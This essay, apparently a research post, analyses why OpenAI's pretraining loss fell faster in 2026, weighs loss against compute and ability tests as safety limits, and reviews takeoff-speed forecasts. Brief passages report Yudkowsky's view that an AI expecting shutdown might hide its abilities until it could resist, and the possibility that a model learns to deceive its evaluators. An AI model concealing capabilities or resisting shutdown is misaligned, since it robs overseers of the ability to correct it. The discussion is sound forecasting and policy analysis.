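OpenAI could have trained larger models with its old methods. A year's growth in its chips and a tenfold larger share of them for one run would together have given the fortyfold increase in compute worked out earlier, which is close to the low end of the last row. So more compute could explain the bend almost by itself, but only if the company had been keeping its pretraining runs small.

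Patel and Han note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than the most compute-efficient recipe uses, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The resulting loss is higher than the same training compute could achieve. A company that went back to larger models could lower its loss quickly without extra training compute or any new method.

Better methods, including better data, would also lower the loss, and AI systems may have found some of these methods. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by training models on different data mixtures and comparing the results.

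The timing makes it less likely that AI assistance was the main cause of the bend at OpenAI. Grendel1209 describes a roughly 900% rise in OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools, but that rise began in July, about five months after the bend. AI may still have helped with the later models.

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, and METR added it to its analysis. As Techkoll reports, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If AI assistance were the main cause of the faster fall, I would expect the change to be sharper at Anthropic, where METR attributes most of a doubling in the pace of progress to AI. The two companies measured loss on different datasets, so this is only a loose comparison.

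gw's account of stored-up research fits these facts best. gw cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw then estimates five to six months between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for one more large run, or several overlapping ones, using its compute overhang. gw considers it a mistake for METR to have left this explanation out and calls the main plot "clickbaity".

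The account doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, since Anthropic doesn't seem to have had a two-year backlog. A cause common to both companies may therefore have contributed, and AI assistance is an obvious candidate.

### Whether the test itself is at fault

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of measurement. According to Ivanov, he objects that OpenAI tests its models on code and has trained recent ones with more emphasis on code, which would make loss fall faster on the test than on text in general. Raschka gives an example of how this could happen unintentionally, since he counts working out how much code to put in the training mix among the likely sources of pretraining gains.

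In their own experiments, Patel and Han avoided this problem by comparing models on question-answering tests instead of by loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different datasets. OpenAI's models surely differ in their training data too.

Ivanov checked whether the choice of text matters by measuring 19 downloadable models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The three measures correlated strongly, and his estimates hardly changed when he switched between them. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, but the evidence is indirect, because a pattern across other companies' models might not reveal it if one company sharply increased its share of code in 2026.

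OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict, so the loss of a model that hadn't improved would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then hide real progress. This could make the plateau look flatter than it was and exaggerate the factor of seven, but a change made in 2024 can't produce a bend in 2026.

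Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact, though he notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Anthropic's curve also makes it less likely that the shape is purely an artifact, since it comes from different data and seems to bend in the same year.

### The plot against compute

Each explanation predicts something different for the plot of loss against training compute, and for the next year or two.

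| Explanation | Loss plotted against training compute | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs with old methods | New models lie on the line through the old ones | The fall slows once OpenAI has used its spare chips |
| Better methods | New models lie below the old line, perhaps on a steeper one | The pace depends on the supply of new ideas |
| AI-assisted research | The same as for better methods | The fall stays fast or speeds up |
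| Stored-up research and spare compute | New models lie far to the right and below the old line | The fall returns to an ordinary pace |
| Change in training data to favour code | New models lie below the old line on code but not on other text | Loss on other text shows a weaker bend |

If OpenAI's research backlog held two years of progress at threefold a year, its new models should need about a ninth of the compute that the old line implies. A larger gap would suggest that the backlog was not the only cause. A model that is unusually large for its training budget would also fall below the old line, so the plot would need to show model size too.

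Nobody outside OpenAI can draw this plot, because the company published losses and dates without training compute. Raschka says he would still love to see it. Epoch AI's earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* plots 231 models for which the researchers knew the loss, date and compute, and they still needed a statistical model to separate scale from efficiency. OpenAI's record has 13 models and no compute figures.

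Compute figures alone wouldn't fully separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale, since OpenAI changed both together. OpenAI could separate them fairly cheaply by training a small model with the 2026 recipe, using the same amount of data and compute as GPT-4, and comparing its loss with GPT-4's. If GPT-4's run used a hundredth of the compute of the latest run, the extra run would add 1% to the cost of training.

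One run might still mislead, because a small test would miss most of the gain from scale-dependent methods. Developers would have to run the old and new recipes at several sizes. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks companies to publish the data that would let outsiders measure such effects. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. If so, scale hardly changes between measurements, and their internal figures should contain little of this distortion. Outsiders' figures could contain more of it when they compare models several years apart, because scale changes more over that time.

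Even the best version of the plot couldn't show whether AI or people came up with a method, because the method saves the same compute either way. Research logs and the calendar could help with that. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If the loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, gw's backlog of two years of stored research will be a poor explanation, because that backlog can only be used up once.

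### Loss bends in one year and capability in another

A sevenfold change in slope ought to be visible in what models can do, but Techkoll reports that so far neither of two capability indices, ECI and METR's own MCI, has a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

The earlier break in ECI, in 2024, came when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the break around the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. Someone who followed only the loss would have missed that acceleration, though they could have missed the 2026 one by following only ECI.

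On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation. They think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Getting better at using tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. The balance between predicting text and using tokens has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

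Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, 12 of those points come from better use of long reasoning and 2 from better prediction due to pretraining. In 2026 the split becomes 4 and 10. The contribution of pretraining has grown fivefold, but the index still rises in a straight line.

METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its usual research. The hypothesis doesn't explain why progress in using tokens would slow just as pretraining sped up. Developers may have moved staff and chips to pretraining, or the timing may be partly coincidence. The indices may also be too coarse to show such a recent change, in which case the next few models should reveal it.

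### Limits on compute, on loss or on tested abilities

Pachocki published the record to support a policy proposal, which Kaplan describes as a series of "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that each laboratory would adopt for itself. A laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the laboratories had already agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards, and he hopes perplexity can be part of them.

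The main argument for limiting loss instead of compute is that algorithms keep getting more efficient, so a developer under a compute cap can keep building better models. A loss limit applies however the developer lowered the loss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Cotra also calls perplexity a natural metric for limits.

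Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved scores on capability measures while barely changing loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which a limit on loss would have treated as equally advanced even though their capability scores differ by 22 points.

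Ivanov found that, at a fixed perplexity, downloadable models improved at about half their usual pace. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75% of the former pace. The true slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov adds that halving the pace might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount.

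According to Lorica, Anthropic raises that problem too. Laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment difficulties. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train. Once the limit rose, they could apply everything they had learned all at once, and the loss would drop much as gw thinks it did at OpenAI in 2026.

The size of that drop would depend on the kind of limit. Suppose developers wait two years while their methods improve threefold a year, and regulators then raise a compute cap tenfold. The next model would have 90 times the effective compute of the last one, though the regulators may have expected only ten times. If regulators instead set the new limit as a level of loss, the improved methods can get the developer to that level quickly but no lower. A series of closely spaced loss limits would therefore control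 the size of each pretraining step better than a series of compute limits, but neither would control how much reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

| Limit on | Larger pretraining runs | Better pretraining methods | Better reinforcement learning | When a developer knows it will exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Covers them | Misses them | Covers only the extra compute | Before training |
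| Pretraining loss | Covers them | Covers them | Misses it | Roughly before, from smaller runs, and exactly during training |
| Tested abilities | Covers them if they raise the ability | Covers them if they raise the ability | Covers it if it raises the ability | After testing a trained model |

A loss limit is also easier to evade than a compute limit. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could be arbitrarily capable. That trick would be obvious, but a company could find subtler ones, such as leaving the kind of text used in the test out of pretraining and teaching it to the model later.

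Companies would have to agree on a common text and a way to correct for different tokenizers before they could use the same numerical limit. Mowshowitz thinks the numbers don't need to be comparable between laboratories at first, because the most important thing is how loss changes from one model to the next within a family. Those changes would be enough to reveal a bend like OpenAI's, but not to determine whether two companies had reached the same limit.

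Tests of specific abilities come closest to measuring what people fear, and they include the effects of reinforcement learning. Anthropic has said it prefers them, though Mowshowitz complained in late November that it had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Such tests quickly stop being useful, and Lorica notes that loss has remained useful as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A developer also has to train a model before testing it, so the system already exists inside the company when the results arrive.

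Pachocki's proposal allows for measurements besides loss, so a developer could use a loss limit to decide when to stop pretraining and ability tests to decide how far to take reinforcement learning. The developer would need to repeat the tests as training continued, because GPT-4o's loss did not indicate what o3 would be able to do.

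## Continuous and discontinuous takeoff once the curve is put on a calendar

A smooth curve against compute can help forecast takeoff if someone also estimates how fast developers will move along it. Davidson (2023) did this with an economic model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He estimated how much more effective compute developers would need to go from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it, then simulated how long that would take them. The compute-centric slides discussed earlier contain a simpler version of this calculation.

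### Davidson's model

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. He admits 20% is fairly arbitrary. AI could reach a threshold of 5% through a few one-off successes such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

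His best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% level, or four orders of magnitude. He considers anything from one to eight orders plausible because the evidence is thin. He compared GPT-2 with GPT-3 and guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough. He counts each as a 300-fold increase, which gives about five orders. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, and he extrapolates that a brain ten times larger would add 120 points, though he calls this extrapolation heroic. If a model ten times larger needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is two orders.

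The gap could also be narrower because jobs are hard to split up. If a company has to reorganise a whole office before AI can take over a fifth of the work, an AI good enough to justify the reorganisation may be nearly good enough to do the rest.

Next he estimated the speed. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of algorithmic efficiency $A$, operations per dollar $H$ and dollars spent $S$, so the growth rates add:

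$$\frac{d \log (AHS)}{dt} = \frac{d \log A}{dt} + \frac{d \log H}{dt} + \frac{d \log S}{dt}$$

With human investment alone, he expected the total to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers kept raising the largest run's share of the world's chips, and by about 0.4 a year once they no longer could. At those rates, four orders of magnitude take about eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives about 12 years.

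Then he added automation. If AI does a fraction $x$ of research tasks, people can concentrate on the others, and the amount of research done per year rises by a factor between

$$\frac{1}{1-x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

Automating a fifth of the tasks multiplies research by 1.25 to 2, automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64. The lower figure in each range assumes that AI does only as much on each of its tasks as people then do on each of theirs. The higher figure assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, with the human tasks limiting research to a degree that Davidson guessed from economic studies. The extra research raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation also enlarges the economy, so there is more money for chips. With these feedback loops, his best-guess takeoff shortens from 12 years to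 five.

He and Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is shorter than the takeoff in his best-guess scenario partly because he threw out combinations of values implying that AI could already automate a noticeable share of the economy, which removed many of the wider gaps. He also allowed for the possibility that research is easier to automate than other work.

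The model assumes continuity, so its results are not evidence that progress will be continuous. It also assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough with the methods of 2020, and it leaves out training data and delays in deployment. Davidson used his judgement to adjust for these limitations. His median stayed at three years, but he gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than four months and another 10% to one of more than 20 years.

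Davidson says the framework can't directly forecast when an AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception. It can forecast when AI could add a given sum to world output, because he has assumed how the share of automated tasks rises with effective compute. Gwern's complaint about perplexity applies here too, since nobody has a similar curve relating effective compute to persuasion.

### The same gap at different speeds

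The table divides gaps of different sizes by constant growth rates.

| Extra effective compute needed | At 2.5× a year | At 10× a year | At 100× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.5 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 100× | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10,000× | 10 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 100,000,000× | 20 years | 8 years | 4 years |

The left-hand column shows Davidson's long-run rate from human investment alone. Recent growth has been closer to the rate in the middle column, at about 12-fold a year, which would take developers across his best-guess gap in 3.7 years with no further help from AI. They have been progressing faster than he expected people to manage alone. But that pace includes a fourfold yearly increase in compute, which they can't sustain for long unless the economy grows much faster.

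Assuming a constant rate also leaves out the effect of feedback. Suppose developers cross the first order of magnitude at half an order a year, and the speed doubles with each order they cross. The four orders take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, for a total of 3.75 years instead of the eight it would take at the starting speed. The first order takes more than half of that time, and effective compute rises a hundredfold in the last nine months.

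In the simulations, most takeoffs shorter than a year combine a narrow gap with a largest training run that could still use a much larger share of the world's chips. In some, AI is also already doing much of the research at the start. None of them requires a jump in the curve of performance against compute.

### Christiano's economic test

Christiano defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He predicted slow takeoff, but gave about a one-in-three chance that takeoff would be faster. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even slow takeoff would be far outside recent experience.

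His main reason is that anyone who can build an impressive machine could usually have built a slightly less impressive but still useful one a little earlier. A smooth curve against compute supports part of this, because it implies that a somewhat smaller run of the same method will produce a somewhat weaker model. But the curve doesn't show that anyone will use the weaker model, or that they will have four years to use it before a better one replaces it.

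Historical growth data partly support Christiano's view. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* lists how long world output took to double in each period and divides each doubling time by the next. A four-year doubling followed directly by a one-year doubling would give a ratio of 4. The ratios stayed between 2 and 3 from 1100 to 1913, which includes the Industrial Revolution, and have been below 2 since. The only plausible ratio above 4 comes from around the agricultural revolution. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition to advanced AI, and put the chance of one above 8 at more than 20%.

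Steady AI progress can still fail the test, as the forum essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues. AI may grow smoothly for years while it is too small a part of the economy to affect the total, and then dominate it almost at once. A commenter on the essay worked out the condition, assuming that AI can replace human labour completely. Let human output stay at 1 and let AI output $a$ grow by a factor $g$ each year. World output first doubles within a year when

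$$1 + ga = 2(1 + a), \quad \text{so} \quad a = \frac{1}{g-2}$$

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth of world output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2 | 2.9× |
| 3× | 1 | 2.0× |
| 4× | 0.5 | 1.5× |
| 10× | 0.125 | 1.1× |

AI output follows a smooth exponential in every row. Takeoff counts as slow only if world output doubles in the last column. The dividing line is close to threefold growth a year, where a little ordinary growth in human output is enough to change the result.

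The substitution assumption matters because AI can't replace bricks or factory floors. Davidson's self-described wild guess is that unlimited AI labour with no additional machinery would raise world output only about sixfold, but would make chip research progress about 100 times faster. Under those conditions, AI could become extremely capable before GDP changed much. Companies also take time to adopt new tools, which delays the effect on GDP further. GDP therefore seems a poor early warning of dangerous abilities, although it is a reasonable measure of how much AI has changed ordinary life.

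### Smooth trends that miss what matters

Yudkowsky doubts that economic changes will provide much warning of dangerous AI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thinks AI could destroy the world before driverless cars go on sale to the public. Governments can delay approval of a car for years, but a dangerous AI doesn't need approval. An AI that expected people to shut it down might also conceal its abilities until it was strong enough to resist. In either case, capability could rise smoothly while publicly visible progress stayed flat.

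He also thinks capability itself may jump, and cites human evolution. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. The two steps are about the same length on a logarithmic axis of brain size, so someone looking only at that axis would have had no reason to expect such different results.

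Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent or use technology. Small changes could therefore improve that ability enormously, just as a company with excellent products but no sales department could multiply its sales overnight by creating one. AI companies do try to make their models useful, so they should already have made the easy improvements. This weakens the analogy considerably, but only for abilities that developers are trying to improve. A model could still learn to deceive its evaluators, for example, as a by-product of training for something else.

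The two men also disagree about self-improvement. Yudkowsky argues that the historical pace of technology depends on the speed and quality of human thought, so there is no reason for it to continue once AI does the thinking. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. METR estimates that overall progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, which looks like the mediocre stage Christiano predicted. The compute curve contains no information about how long that stage will last.

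### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for cases in which a single advance put a measure that people cared about more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend. It verified about five and found several other likely cases. It then examined the arguments that AI will be an exception, found none convincing, and left the question open.

One of those arguments is that developers can copy a finished AI onto huge numbers of machines, so the world might go from no human-level AIs to millions almost immediately. AI Impacts answers that all software can be copied this way. A company can install millions of copies of a better audio player at once, but each replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying is therefore unlikely to cause a jump, though it can amplify one.

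A subtler argument for a sudden jump is that an AI's skills are uneven. An AI has to reach human level at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. A driverless car that is safe enough in all conditions, for example, might be vastly better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that the same thing should happen whenever one process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare.

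Self-improvement needs different treatment because a feedback loop speeds up progress gradually, with each step only a little faster than the last. Strictly speaking, that isn't a discontinuity, though it could feel like a jump to people living through it. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common and seldom run far enough to dominate. It says the argument for fast takeoff from self-improvement would be strong if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. Davidson's is a quantitative model of the loop, and it often produces fast growth. So someone can accept that jumps are rare and still expect a short takeoff.

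Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a jump of more than ten years' progress around the human range. At his long-run rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, ten years of progress is four orders of magnitude, enough to cross his entire best-guess gap at once. A smooth curve for current methods gives some reason to doubt that adding compute will cause such a jump, but it can't rule out a jump from a new method, because it includes no data on that method.

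### Disputes over the words

A takeoff can also be both discontinuous and slow. Suppose the gap is eight orders of magnitude and a new method crosses two of them in a day. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, those two would otherwise have taken five years, and the remaining six would still take 15.

*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will hear "slow" as a claim that advanced AI is far away. In Davidson's model, a slower takeoff can mean that full automation arrives sooner. This happens when he holds fixed the compute needed for full automation and lowers the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks. That AI then appears earlier, when training runs are smaller, and has more time to speed up research.

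The essay recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp", with "soft" and "hard" as acceptable alternatives. It accepts "continuous" and "discontinuous", with the caveat that they are probably too long for people to keep using. "Continuous" can also wrongly suggest that progress is predictable. An S-curve is continuous, but someone who has seen only its early part can't tell where it will flatten. The jumps in a staircase with equal steps are easy to predict, even though it is discontinuous.

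### Forecasts at the end of 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, predicted in November that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 if developers did not deliberately slow down. It defines this as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

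Their largest reason was METR's report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's chart shows the growth of the company's capability index rising from about 15 points a year to about 29. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress. This agrees with a simple reading of METR's figures, in which progress is 1.9 times as fast and, if AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone gives a factor of 1.72.

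They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
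| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation. The straight-line method assumes that Anthropic's faster pace will continue but not that AI caused it, so the dispute over the cause only partly undermines it. The February date relies much more heavily on the feedback loop, and it comes from a model that had just badly underestimated the speed-up. Three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The forecasters list possible reasons for the miss but reach no firm conclusion, so the runs that happen to match may not reliably predict what comes next.

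The group's forecasts changed considerably during the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which would put the scenario's takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The February and November comparisons concern different quantities, so both could be right, but they show how much one new measurement can change this kind of forecast.

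The group's main model also uses effective compute, and has to specify how much is needed to fully automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described the weakness of their original method, which set the requirement from METR's time horizons. Nobody knows what length of task an AI must complete before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, or whether any finite length would be enough. They came to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to the ability in question but harder to measure.

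### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than the technology will. The view goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet.

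Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. Even if AI made discovery instantaneous, patients would wait eight years instead of 12. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a reason to ask whether regulators can make testing faster and more efficient, and they criticise people who assume the present delay is fixed.

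Much of this is compatible with the AI Futures Project's dates. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 even if hospitals took another decade to change. The AI Futures Project relies on research labour leading to better models and better models leading to new abilities, while Kapoor and colleagues focus mostly on the later step, from abilities to effects on society. Davidson also expects AI's impact to grow more slowly than its capabilities, unless superhuman AI finds a way around the delays.

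They conflict over AI research itself. Davidson expected only short delays there, because a laboratory using AI internally faces fewer regulations and no distrustful customers. If so, slow institutions elsewhere would hardly delay the feedback loop. Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason for doubt. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected frontier agents' papers. METR's estimate, by contrast, comes from an index made up mostly of tasks with clear goals and checkable results. If AI still finds it difficult to choose and judge research problems, people will still limit progress inside the laboratories too, and a superhuman researcher will probably arrive later than 2027.
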